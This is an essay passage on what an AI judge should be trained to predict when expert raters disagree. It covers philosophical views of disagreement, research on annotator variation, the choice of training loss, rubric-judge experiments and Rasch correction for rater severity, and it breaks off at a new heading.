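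White's main worry is that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. If one pill made people believe a claim, another made them believe its opposite, and both beliefs were rational, there would seem to be no reason to study the evidence instead of taking a pill at random. Schoenfield answers that people expect their own standards to lead them to the truth, so they have reason to apply those standards instead of taking a random pill. They can't justify their standards without relying on them, but neither can a defender of uniqueness. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that appealing to standards doesn't solve the arbitrariness problem.

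Schoenfield's answer, even if right, works only for the person who holds the standards. Schoenfield grants that from a neutral standpoint, taking the pill may look as good as weighing the evidence, and a developer choosing between two experts' scores is in nearly that position. Permissivism may entitle each expert to keep their own score, but it gives the developer no reason to prefer either one.

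The debate also affects whom people should trust. Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend uniqueness partly because people call a belief rational to mark it as one that others can rely on. Permissivism makes the word less useful for this purpose. Schoenfield accepts that an atheist who thinks theism is rational need not defer to a priest about miracles, even if the priest knows the Bible much better. On this view, people who use a judge's scores need to know whether the expert it learned from weighs things as they do, as well as whether that expert is rational and well informed.

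Philosophers still disagree about uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude toward a claim. Kelly argues against it in *Evidence Can Be Permissive*. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) defend it with a new argument in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*. They report the objection that earlier arguments show at most that the same evidence can't make two different views rational options for one person. If so, two people with different standards, the case that matters here, could still rationally hold different views on the same evidence.

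### Shared values, weighed differently

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that disagreement of this kind is normal in science. Scientists share criteria for a good theory, including accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for new research. They can still choose different theories because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria can conflict.

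Kuhn's example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the Sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it decades later. Whether it was simpler depended on how one measured simplicity. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either system, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to explain the broad pattern of the planets' movements. Two astronomers who both valued simplicity could therefore disagree about which system was simpler, or about how much simplicity mattered.

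Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values that influence a scientist's choice of theory, not as rules that dictate it. He also thought the variation among scientists was useful. If they all followed one rule, they would all change theories at the same moment, and nobody would develop a new theory while it still looked worse than the old one.

As with Kuhn's list, experts can accept every word of a rubric that lists novelty, feasibility and market size and still apply different standards. But Kuhn's example does not show that all of them can be right. The astronomers on both sides may have been reasonable, but those who denied that the planets go round the Sun were wrong.

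### Whether both experts can be right

Kölbel makes the bolder claim that some areas allow faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. There is a short argument that this can't happen. Either the claim or its negation is true, so one of the two people believes something untrue. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so that person has made one.

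Kölbel solves this by changing the last principle to say that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective. A perspective assigns truth or falsity to claims. On many subjects, everyone's perspective has to agree. If one person is right that a room contains 25 chairs, nobody else can be right to deny it. On other subjects, perspectives may differ, and Kölbel thinks people learn which subjects allow this when they learn to talk. A parent will correct a child who miscounts the chairs, but not one who likes a flavour of ice cream that the parent dislikes.

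An opinion on such a subject can still be mistaken. Someone who compares the looks of two film stars after forgetting what one of them looked like can be wrong by their own standard. Similarly, an expert who misread the patent may have given the wrong score even by the expert's own standard.

Others accept that one party must be wrong but deny that this party is to blame. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) defends a version of this view in which at least one person believes something false even though both follow the norms for forming beliefs. Kölbel finds such views puzzling when applied to taste, because it is unclear what could make one of two people wrong if both know all the relevant facts and reason flawlessly.

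An expert's overall score usually combines questions that have one correct answer with questions that may not. Whether a legal memo cites an overturned case has one correct answer. So does whether a product will make a profit, although the evidence may support several reasonable forecasts. How much weight to give novelty relative to feasibility is the best candidate for a question on which both experts can be right, but even that depends on the purpose of the score. If a fund has to earn its money back within three years, an expert who gives feasibility little weight is giving it bad advice. If the instructions don't state a purpose, it is hard to say what fact would make a 70% weight on novelty correct and a 60% weight incorrect. Most parts of a score can therefore have one correct answer even if the total does not.

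### When disagreement is a reason to compromise

Pooling the experts' scores is defensible when there is one correct answer and nobody knows who has it. The defence rests on conciliationism, the view that people should move towards the opinion of an epistemic peer who disagrees with them. A peer is, roughly, someone equally likely to be right.

The standard example, from Christensen, is a restaurant bill. Two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. In their many past disagreements, each has been right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen argues that both friends should now regard $43 and $45 as about equally likely. The same goes for two equally successful weather forecasters who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, even though they use some judgment as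 well as calculation.

In *Reflection and disagreement* (2007), Elga defends the equal weight view, a strong form of conciliationism that gives a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. Elga argues that denying this view leads to absurdity. A person could note a series of disagreements with a peer, assume that the peer had made most of the mistakes, and conclude that they were the better thinker, with no evidence except the disagreements.

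Giving two answers equal weight doesn't always mean averaging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains that the friends in the restaurant should compromise on how confident they are in each answer. They don't have to believe that each person owes $44, which both may be able to rule out. In another of its examples, two equally reliable thermometers read 72 and 75 degrees in the same room. The midpoint is a sensible estimate there, provided that each thermometer tends to be off by a little in either direction.

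Scores of 2 and 4 don't show why two experts disagree. If the experts share a standard and their scores vary randomly around it, 3 is the best guess. But if one of them overlooked an existing product, the better-informed expert's score is probably right, and a judge trained to predict 3 will be wrong whether that score is 2 or 4.

Philosophers who defend steadfast views think people can sometimes keep their opinion after learning that a peer disagrees. Some say the people on each side have private evidence, such as an intuition they can't pass on. Others say people are entitled to a basic trust in their own faculties. In an early paper, Kelly argued that the original evidence still supports whatever it supported before the disagreement was discovered. These arguments are of limited use to a developer, who has no private intuition about the item and has to choose between the experts as an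 outsider.

Another steadfast reply, which does matter for the design of a judge, is that if the evidence permits several answers, a peer's different answer need not be a sign that anyone has made a mistake. Schoenfield argues that the friends in the restaurant should lose confidence because one of them has clearly miscalculated, but that two people can keep their views if they have reason to think that both are rational and that they differ only in their standards. Martin, in *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?*, uses a different argument to reach a related conclusion, that disagreement can reveal a likely error only among people who already agree on what would justify an answer.

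The main argument for averaging, that it cancels out errors, does not apply here. In the earlier example of ideas X and Y, one rater clearly preferred X and the other clearly preferred Y because they weighted novelty and feasibility differently. Neither rater made an error. Averaging their scores gives a tie at 3.5, which reflects a third standard, with equal weights, that neither rater holds.

That standard may be a fair compromise, but that would justify it as fair, not as accurate. Hiring more raters won't solve this, because as the panel grows, the average settles on the typical weighting of the kind of people on it. A panel of engineers and a panel of investors would settle on different scores. Averaging several scores that one rater gave the same item on different days is much easier to justify, because it reduces occasion noise without changing the rater's standard.

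### Hume's joint verdict

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) takes a position between the view that only one verdict is correct and the view that each person has a separate truth. Hume agreed that beauty depends on human feeling but thought it absurd to treat all tastes as equal. He argued that better critics have good sense and fine perception, have practised and compared many works, and are free of prejudice. For him, the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such critics.

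Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine. Both say the wine is good, but one complains of a hint of leather and the other of a hint of iron. The company laughs at both, until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. Each man had noticed something real that everyone else had missed, so a majority vote would have gone against both of them.

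But Hume thought good critics could disagree without anyone being at fault, because of their temperaments or the customs of their age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume thought it pointless to argue anyone out of such preferences.

If developers applied Hume's view to expert ratings, they would exclude unqualified and biased raters, correct failures of perception, and treat what the remaining raters agree on as the shared standard. Where those raters still differed because of temperament, an AI judge would have no shared verdict to match. This view fits the mixed nature of expert scores better than the assumption that every item has a single correct answer.

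Hume's account has two weaknesses. First, it may be circular, because it is hard to identify good critics without already knowing which works are good. Hume replied that whether someone is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact, and developers can partly check such facts, for example by looking at conflicts of interest or testing whether a rater notices planted errors. Second, Hume gave no procedure for telling a blameless difference from an error that nobody has spotted yet. If two well-qualified experts score an idea 2 and 4, his essay gives no way to tell which kind of case it is.

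### What discussion can resolve

One way to find out why experts disagree is to let them discuss the case. Someone can point out an oversight, but experts who weigh the criteria differently may understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, studied retinal photographs that doctors use to detect diabetic eye disease. Three retinal specialists graded the images separately, then discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. The researchers compared this consensus with the majority vote of ophthalmologists who had not discussed the images. The two differed most often because the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels (36% of discrepancies). Image artifacts accounted for another 20% and misclassified bleeding for 16%.

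These are mostly failures of perception, and a colleague can correct them by pointing at the screen. For moderate or worse disease, the majority vote still missed about 16% of the cases that the specialists' consensus identified. The argument for a single standard is strong for tasks like this, and a judge trained on majority votes would learn to overlook what most graders overlook. However, the study measured errors against the specialists' consensus, so it can't show how often that consensus was wrong.

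Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) studied tasks where raters have less evidence to cite for their answers. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, crowd workers discussed their answers on two text-classification tasks, one of which was to recognize sarcasm. Discussion settled some disagreements but not others, depending on the task, the case, how far the workers agreed beforehand, and how they conducted the discussion. The participants were not experts, so the results are weak evidence of how often experts would resolve their differences. But they suggest that developers shouldn't assume in advance that every disagreement is an error, or that none is.

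When a disagreement survives discussion, one or both sides may still be at fault. Kelly describes psychological research in which people who disagreed about questions such as whether capital punishment deters crime moved further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence. Two experts may keep their scores after discussion because they have different values, or because both are stubborn.

Agreement after discussion also doesn't mean that the group has found the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Kelly in which the evidence supports only 30% confidence in a hypothesis. Two people misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. They meet and settle on 80%. They now agree, but their shared estimate is 50 points too high, the same as their average error before they met.

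Real groups can also converge for other wrong reasons. A junior rater may give in to a senior one, or everyone may agree just so they can go home. A rater may also adopt a colleague's weights without learning anything new about the item, much as one of White's pills might replace someone's standards. The recorded consensus score would be the same in all these cases.

Developers can learn more by keeping each rater's original score and asking the reason for any change. A rater who says "I missed the existing product" gives evidence of a corrected error, while one who says "I suppose novelty matters more" is describing a change of standard. Developers can also have the raters score new items separately a few weeks later. If the old differences return, the discussion settled only the cases the raters talked about and left their individual standards in place.

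## What a judge could be asked to predict

When experts still disagree after discussing an idea, a developer training a judge has several careful scores for it and must decide what the judge's score should match. There are at least six candidates for this quantity, the judge's target. In the table, i is an item, j is a rater, and Y_ij is the score that rater j gives item i.

| Target | Symbol | The judge makes an error when |
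|---|---|---|
| A later outcome in the world | O_i | events turn out differently from its prediction |
| The verdict that a written standard requires | W_i | it misapplies the text or misreads the item |
| A latent shared value that raters report imperfectly | θ_i | it misses the true value, even if it matches the raters |
| The pooled label | M_i = pool(Y_i1, …, Y_in) | it differs from this panel's mean, median or majority |
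| The rating distribution | P_i(y) | it gets the share of raters who give some score wrong |
| A named rater's verdict | Y_ij | it differs from rater j's score |

An outcome doesn't depend on how anyone scored the item. If every expert expects a product to earn back its funding within five years and it doesn't, a judge that agreed with them is wrong. A written standard's verdict, W_i, doesn't depend on the scores either, because a whole panel can misapply a rubric. But if the rubric doesn't cover the case, W_i is undefined, and neither a 3 nor a 4 is an error.

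The latent shared value is the single correct score that the usual case for pooling assumes. It can't be observed directly, but *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, describes models that infer it from the scores while estimating each rater's typical errors.

The pooled label is calculated from the raters' scores and can differ from the latent value, though developers often treat the two as the same. Suppose four of five raters overlook an existing product and give an idea a 4, while the fifth knows the product and gives a 2. A judge that answers 2 is wrong about the median, which is 4, but may be right about the latent value.

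Who is in the majority also matters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a check on whether a judge preserves the raters' shared signal. It simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed the check when the larger group dominated the pool.

No single score can match a distribution of ratings, so a judge asked to predict the distribution has to give the share of raters who chose each possible score. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition in which systems predicted both this distribution and each rater's own verdict on the same data. In one item, four raters judged on a scale from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean, 1.25, is more than two points from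 every rater's answer. One task was to predict that a quarter of the raters would give each of these scores. The other was to predict each rater's score from the rater's ID. A system that predicted the right four scores but assigned them to the wrong raters would do perfectly on the first task and badly on the second.

Predicting a named rater's verdicts can mean predicting the verdicts the rater actually gives or those the rater's own standard implies. If an expert who would normally give a 3 gives a 2 by mistake, a judge that predicts 3 matches the expert's standard but not the score given. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

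Xu and Jurgens sort the methods in their survey by what they predict: a consensus label, individual raters' labels, the labels of groups of raters, or a distribution of labels. Their list doesn't include outcomes or written standards, presumably because the survey covers methods that learn from raters' labels. Most of the technical work on disagreement therefore assumes that the right target is some function of human scores.

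Hirota and colleagues tested their aggregate and personalized judges and a third that saw only the rubric. Each was based on a different assumption about what a judge should predict, but they compared all three with the individual expert's scores. An aggregate judge that reproduced the pooled label perfectly would still lose points whenever the expert differed from the panel.

### A winner that neither expert would choose

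Suppose two experts score three new ideas for novelty and feasibility and agree on every score. Expert A gives novelty 80% of the weight in the overall verdict and feasibility 20%. Expert B does the reverse.

| Idea | Novelty | Feasibility | Expert A | Expert B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Y | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Z | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Expert A ranks X first and expert B ranks Y first. Both rank Z second, but the pooled label ranks it first. As in the earlier example with 70% weights, averaging has produced a standard with equal weights, which neither expert uses.

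Z may still be a sensible choice if the experts have to fund one idea together. Each expert rated Z one point below their favourite, while expert B rated X 2.4 points below theirs. But the judge's ranking doesn't mean that the experts think Z is best.

The rating distribution avoids this mistake, since it shows that the experts agree about Z and are split over X and Y. However, it is the same for X and Y, with half the scores at 4.2 and half at 1.8, so expert A can't use it to decide which of the two to look at. Only predictions for named raters keep track of who gave which score. They can also be combined into a distribution or a pooled label, but they can't be recovered from either. In the LeWiDi competition, the three best systems all predicted individual raters first and derived the distribution from those predictions.

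### How training selects a target

To train a judge, developers choose a loss, a formula that penalises its errors, and the judge learns to give the answer with the smallest average penalty. Different losses lead to different answers for the same scores. Suppose four of ten raters give an item a 2, two give it a 3, one a 4 and three a 5.

| Judge's answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Exact matches |
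|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (most common score) | 3.30 | 1.30 | 40% |
| 3 (median) | 1.70 | 1.10 | 20% |
| 3.3 (mean) | 1.61 | 1.16 | 0% |

Each answer is the best by one measure. The mean minimizes squared error, because the average of (x − Y)² equals the variance of the scores plus (x − mean)², and only the second part depends on the judge's answer x. The median minimizes absolute error. Raising x slightly moves it away from every score below it and towards every score above it, so the average error stops falling once equal numbers of scores lie on each side.

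**Log loss** applies to judges that give a probability q(y) to each possible score y. The penalty is −log q(y) for the score a rater gave. If a share p(y) of raters gives each score, the average penalty is −Σ p(y) log q(y), which is smallest when q = p. The judge should therefore answer with the rating distribution, 40%, 20%, 10% and 30%.

A good predictor can look bad when the scoring formula doesn't suit the quantity it predicts. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always predicted the true mean. An "optimist" always predicted 5 and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the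 statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest error when it was measured relative to the forecast. Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know the scoring formula in advance or be told which quantity to report, such as the mean, and that in the second case the formula has to suit that quantity.

The usual way to train an LLM judge combines two targets. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) explains that developers typically train with log loss but then take roughly the model's most likely score as its answer. For the item above, a perfectly trained judge would predict the whole distribution but report a 2. Log loss also ignores how far apart scores are. If the correct score is 1, the loss is the same whether the judge puts most of the probability on 5 or on 2.

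Chiang and colleagues tested an alternative that trains the model by applying squared error to its expected score. For judges that give a score without explaining it first, this raised the average correlation with reference scores on four test sets from 0.488 to 0.623. *REAL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. The expected score can also help without retraining. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier findings that the expected score works better than the most likely score when judges rate summaries and dialogues.

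The loss only determines which summary of the labels a judge learns, so what the judge predicts also depends on where the labels come from. GPT-4 generated the roughly 100,000 training examples that Chiang and colleagues used, including the reference scores, so their judge learned to estimate GPT-4's scores. If developers train a judge with log loss on majority votes, its probabilities describe its uncertainty about the majority. A 70% for "good" then means a 70% chance that the majority would say "good", not that 70% of raters would.

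To get a distribution over raters, developers have to keep the individual scores. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) call this strong perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Weak perspectivism also collects many labels but reduces them to one per item. The simplest strong method includes each item in the training data once for every score it received.

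The judge's best prediction also depends on whether it is told which expert gave each score. If developers train it with squared error on the scores of experts A and B without identifying the expert, its best prediction for idea X is 3.0. If they identify the expert, its best predictions are 4.2 for A and 1.8 for B. In the notation for the parts of a score, the best prediction changes from μ + τ_i, or the panel's version of it, to μ + τ_i + s_j + p_ij. The occasion noise o_ijt averages zero, so under squared error the judge learns the individual expert's standard even though the training data contain slips.

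This is the best answer with unlimited data, but a judge that has seen only a few of an expert's scores may do much worse. An expert's past scores can identify them to the judge in place of a name. Hirota and colleagues put those scores in the prompt, with no training.

Developers can also train a judge on one target and test it against another, often without noticing. Fleisig and colleagues report that most research that models disagreement still tests its models against pooled labels. They attribute this partly to models usually giving a single output, for which the field has few other measures of quality. The choice of test target affects the result even when the judge stays the same. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that the same LLM outputs generally agreed more closely with the majority vote of three human raters than with the raters individually.

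### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Developers choose between a written standard and the raters' own views when they write the raters' instructions, before collecting any scores. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation.

In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view, set out in guidelines, whatever they personally think. A social media company that needs a filter to enforce its content policy wants this kind of data. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey. This suits researchers who want to know what different people find hateful. Prescriptive data support using a written standard as the judge's target, and descriptive data support using the rating distribution or a named rater's verdict.

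Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for groups of raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
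| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who were asked about the criteria but given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinion, so the detailed guidelines must have raised agreement. A developer who gives raters only a brief rubric may therefore be collecting personal opinions rather than judgments against a shared standard.

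Disagreement also means something different under each approach. When raters are asked to follow guidelines, disagreement means that either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should find out which. When raters are asked for their own views, disagreement may reflect a real difference or a careless error. Röttger and colleagues argue that leaving the choice between the approaches open produces data that neither represent a range of views nor consistently reflect one view.

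Neither approach settles what is hateful. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can follow the same text, but the text could be a bad policy. Guidelines also have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment. The innovativeness rubric for business ideas mixes the two approaches, because it sets out levels for everyone to apply but defines a score of 3 by what the individual rater had already thought of.

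### When raters know more than the rubric says

If a judge and its raters apply the same written standard, the judge should do about as well as a rater. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) gives reason to doubt that a shared text is enough. The study tested judges on 5,003 pairs of a piece of work and a criterion, from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. All the judges read the same criterion texts, without scored examples.

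Three of the judges were lower-priced LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch added the Decider in October. For criteria with several levels, they usually took the raters' mean, rounded to the nearest level, as the correct answer. To see how well a human would do, they compared each rater with the rounded mean of the others. These are the shares of exact matches on four of the nine sets:

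| Work judged | Human rater | Jev and the three LLMs | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 51.4% | 13.4–29.8% | 47.1% |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 64.9% | 46.7–56.9% | 41.1% |
| Chat replies (PersonaChat) | 72.6% | 56.4–60.6% | 57.8% |
| Long answers to questions | 55.4% | 65.0–71.6% | 69.5% |

The judges beat the human raters on the long answers, but this may not mean much, because a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer scored 68.1%.

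The gap between the judges and a human rater is largest on the essays. For grammar, Jev and the LLMs matched the label between 0.4% and 19.0% of the time, against 50.4% for a human rater, and on average they scored essays one to two levels lower. The rubric describes level 3 as "some errors in grammar and usage" but doesn't define how many errors count as "some". The raters had been trained to score essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, so they probably compared each essay with others of that kind. The judges had only the rubric's text, which describes level 5 as "native-like facility". On cohesion, where the level descriptions mention things a reader can point to, such as transitional words, the same judges matched the label 35.8–44.6% of the time, close to the human rater's 45.3%.

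Much of the gap on the essays is a difference in severity. Adding one level to every prediction raised the accuracy of Jev and the LLMs to between 46.8% and 59.6%, although Rao and Callison-Burch chose this shift using the same essays. Jev also ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did.

A second comparison used the same criterion for an engaging reply on two collections of chat replies, PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. Jev and the LLMs scored replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters on PersonaChat, but only 0.01 to 0.31 levels below them on Topical-Chat. The raters had given the top level to 59.4% of PersonaChat replies and 34.7% of Topical-Chat replies. One explanation is that the raters compared each reply with others in the same collection, which wasn't part of the criterion.

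The judges made errors if their target was the pooled label, but measured against the written standard, the raters were sometimes wrong instead. For example, one answer in the study claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of the three raters called the answer "entirely accurate", while all five versions of the judges in the main comparison, including two versions of Jev, called it "partially accurate". It is harder to say who was wrong about the essays, because the written standard doesn't specify what counts as "some errors", and the raters were trained to interpret the phrase in a way that suits grading learners.

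Rao and Callison-Burch call their account exploratory. They inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and ran no experiment that changed the wording or added scored examples. The judges might instead share habits from training, or be reluctant to give top scores. The account also does not easily explain the Decider, which read the same text about essays and still came close to the raters. It reached 51.0%, almost the human figure, when it reported its rounded expected level instead of its most likely one. Rao and Callison-Burch found nothing in its disclosed training data to explain this.

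One suggested test is to give the same essays to untrained human readers. If they also scored the essays too low, the likely cause would be unfamiliarity with the scoring conventions. It would also help if raters recorded which guideline they relied on for each item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that they usually don't, so a developer can't tell afterwards whether a score came from the text or from a habit.

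### When events can prove every expert wrong

The pooled label, the rating distribution and a named rater's verdict are all made from human scores, and the latent shared value has to be inferred from those scores. A developer can't use any of these four to discover that the whole panel was wrong in the same way, but can use an outcome to do so. If one expert predicts that a product will attract 10,000 customers, another predicts 50,000, and 300 people buy it, then both experts and their average were wrong. A personalized judge that perfectly predicted either expert's answer would be just as wrong about the number of customers.

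Developers must choose between a shared standard and individual ones if the judge's target is the experts' verdicts, but not if its target is demand. In that case the verdicts are forecasts of demand, and the judge should use them only as far as they help to predict it.

The same goes for the weights experts give each criterion. Suppose records of 200 funded products show that weighting novelty at 40% and feasibility at 60% best predicts profit. Then expert A, who gives novelty 80%, and expert B, who gives it 20%, are both using the wrong weights for predicting profit, however consistently they apply them. Equal weights would be closer, but only because the best weight for novelty happens to be near 50%.

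A study of research ideas provides some evidence that later results can overturn expert ratings. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea written by either an expert or an LLM. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the 24 AI ideas and 0.63 for the 19 human ideas. It also reports that reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective before the work began (6.00 against 4.83), but the AI ideas scored lower on effectiveness afterwards (4.13 against 4.78), though the second difference was not statistically significant.

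The final scores were still expert ratings, so the study didn't strictly measure an outcome. But the reviewers could now see experimental results that they had to guess at earlier. A judge trained to match the first ratings would have learned to prefer the AI ideas, and even perfect agreement with those ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Outcomes are often unavailable. In Hirota and colleagues' data, experts scored market size and user need, but nobody measured whether anyone would buy the products. Demand may take years to appear, and companies usually observe it only for the ideas they fund, so a judge trained on those records learns little about the ideas that experts rejected. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. A product with a 70% chance of success can still fail, so developers need many results to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

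Someone also has to choose which outcome to predict. An investor may want to predict profit after three years, while a hospital wants to know whether a records system will reduce medication errors. The investor and the hospital could agree on both forecasts and still disagree about which idea is better, and sales figures would not resolve that disagreement.

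## Recovering one scale from raters of different strictness

A shared standard is easiest to defend when raters rank the work in the same order and differ only in how strict they are. This was true of the strict and lenient raters who scored ideas A to D. If we know how strict each rater was, we can correct for it and get the same scores from both. An AI judge could then predict the corrected scores.

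Testing organizations often make this correction with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts how likely a rater is to give one score instead of the score just below it:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_i − b_m − c_j − f_k

P_k is the probability that rater j gives item i the score k on task m, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down, so the left side is the log-odds of the higher score over the lower one. On the right, θ_i is the quality of the work, b_m is the difficulty of the task, c_j is the rater's severity, and f_k is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. All four are measured in logits, the unit of log-odds. Strict raters have a positive c_j, whereas they had a negative s_j in the earlier formula.

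Suppose a piece of work has a quality of 1 logit on a pass-or-fail task, and the task and step difficulties are both zero. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the log-odds of a pass are 1 − (−1) = 2, which is a probability of e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. For a severe rater with a severity of +1, the log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0 and the probability is 0.50.

The calculation also works in reverse. Adding each rater's severity to the log-odds gives 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1, so two very different pass rates imply the same quality. Estimating both quality and severity requires many scores.

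It might seem simpler to subtract a fixed amount from the lenient rater's pass rate, but the right amount depends on the work.

| Quality of the work | Lenient rater's chance of passing it | Severe rater's chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 logit | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 logit | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 logits | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The raters are 2 logits apart in every row, but they almost agree about excellent work because both pass nearly all of it.

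### What the correction changes

The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by Thomas Eckes, applies the model to an exam in German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained specialists used three criteria to score essays by 307 people, and most essays had two raters. Despite their training, the raters differed in severity by up to 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread in the writers' estimated proficiency.

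Eckes used these estimates to calculate a "fair" score for each writer, the score that a rater of average severity would give. One writer happened to get the two strictest raters. The writer's average was 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the fair score was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. The correction moved 53 writers (17.3%) by one level, 41 of them down and 12 up.

The same data show why agreement is a poor guide to which raters to trust. Of the 14 pairs of raters, the pair that agreed most often were both lenient, and they gave the same level to 70% of the essays they shared. The two strictest raters came second, at 60%. One of these strict raters agreed with a lenient colleague on only 24% of essays, and whenever they differed, the lenient colleague gave the higher level. A developer choosing raters by agreement would have got a lenient judge from the top pair and a harsh judge from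 the second, and either judge could have passed a check against the raters it was trained on.

"Harsh" here means harsher than the other raters, because the model sets the panel's average severity to zero. If all 18 raters were too strict, the fair scores would be too low. Eckes suggests using benchmark ratings if there is reason to suspect this. The scores can show a common order, but what counts as average strictness depends on who is on the panel.

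### Linacre's case against "scoring machines"

Linacre (1998), in *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, argued against training raters to eliminate their differences in severity. If raters may not disagree, they have to act as interchangeable "scoring machines", like the optical scanners that read multiple-choice forms. Linacre wanted raters to understand the task and use the scale in the same way, but to work independently and not change a score to match a colleague's. Some disagreement should then remain, partly because raters differ in leniency and partly by chance.

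Forcing raters to agree makes their scores less informative because it rewards caution. In a common system, two raters score each performance, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than one point. Raters who disagree too often may lose their place on the panel, so they learn to avoid the ends of the scale when in doubt, since two middling scores are rarely far apart. In the extreme case, two raters who give every performance a 3 agree perfectly but provide no information about the performances.

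Such a system increases reliability, the extent to which scores repeat, but not necessarily validity, since the scores may repeat only because the raters are cautious in the same way. Even a Rasch analysis can give false reassurance because, as Linacre explains, it treats the lack of random variation as a sign of a very precise scale, when in fact the rules of the scoring session produced it.

Clear instructions can raise agreement by giving raters the same criteria, as the detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment. This is close to what Linacre meant by a common point of view. But a developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the majority gives the remaining raters a reason to guess what the majority will say. Eckes quotes McNamara's more modest advice to train raters to be consistent with themselves, accept that stable differences will remain, and compensate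 for them afterwards.

### Linking the raters

Correcting for differences in strictness requires some connection between the raters' scores. Suppose one rater's scores average 2.5 on one batch of ideas and another's average 3.5 on a different batch. The first rater may be stricter or may have been given worse ideas, and we can't determine which from these scores alone, whatever statistical model we use.

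Linacre lists ways around this. Organizers can rotate the pairs of raters or have everyone score a few common pieces. If neither is possible, they can assign the work at random and treat the batches as equally good on average. Not every pair of raters needs to share items. If A and B have scored some of the same work, and so have B and C, the model can compare A with C through B.

In the German exam, one rater connected the other 17 by scoring two essays from each of their piles. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups whose severities nobody could compare. Even with the raters connected, the severity estimates were less precise for those who had given fewer ratings. The standard error was 0.15 logits for a rater who had given 204 ratings and 0.30 for one who had given 60.

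People building AI judges should plan the overlap between raters before collecting scores and record who gave each score, because a dataset that contains only pooled labels can't be corrected for strictness later.

### Plus disease

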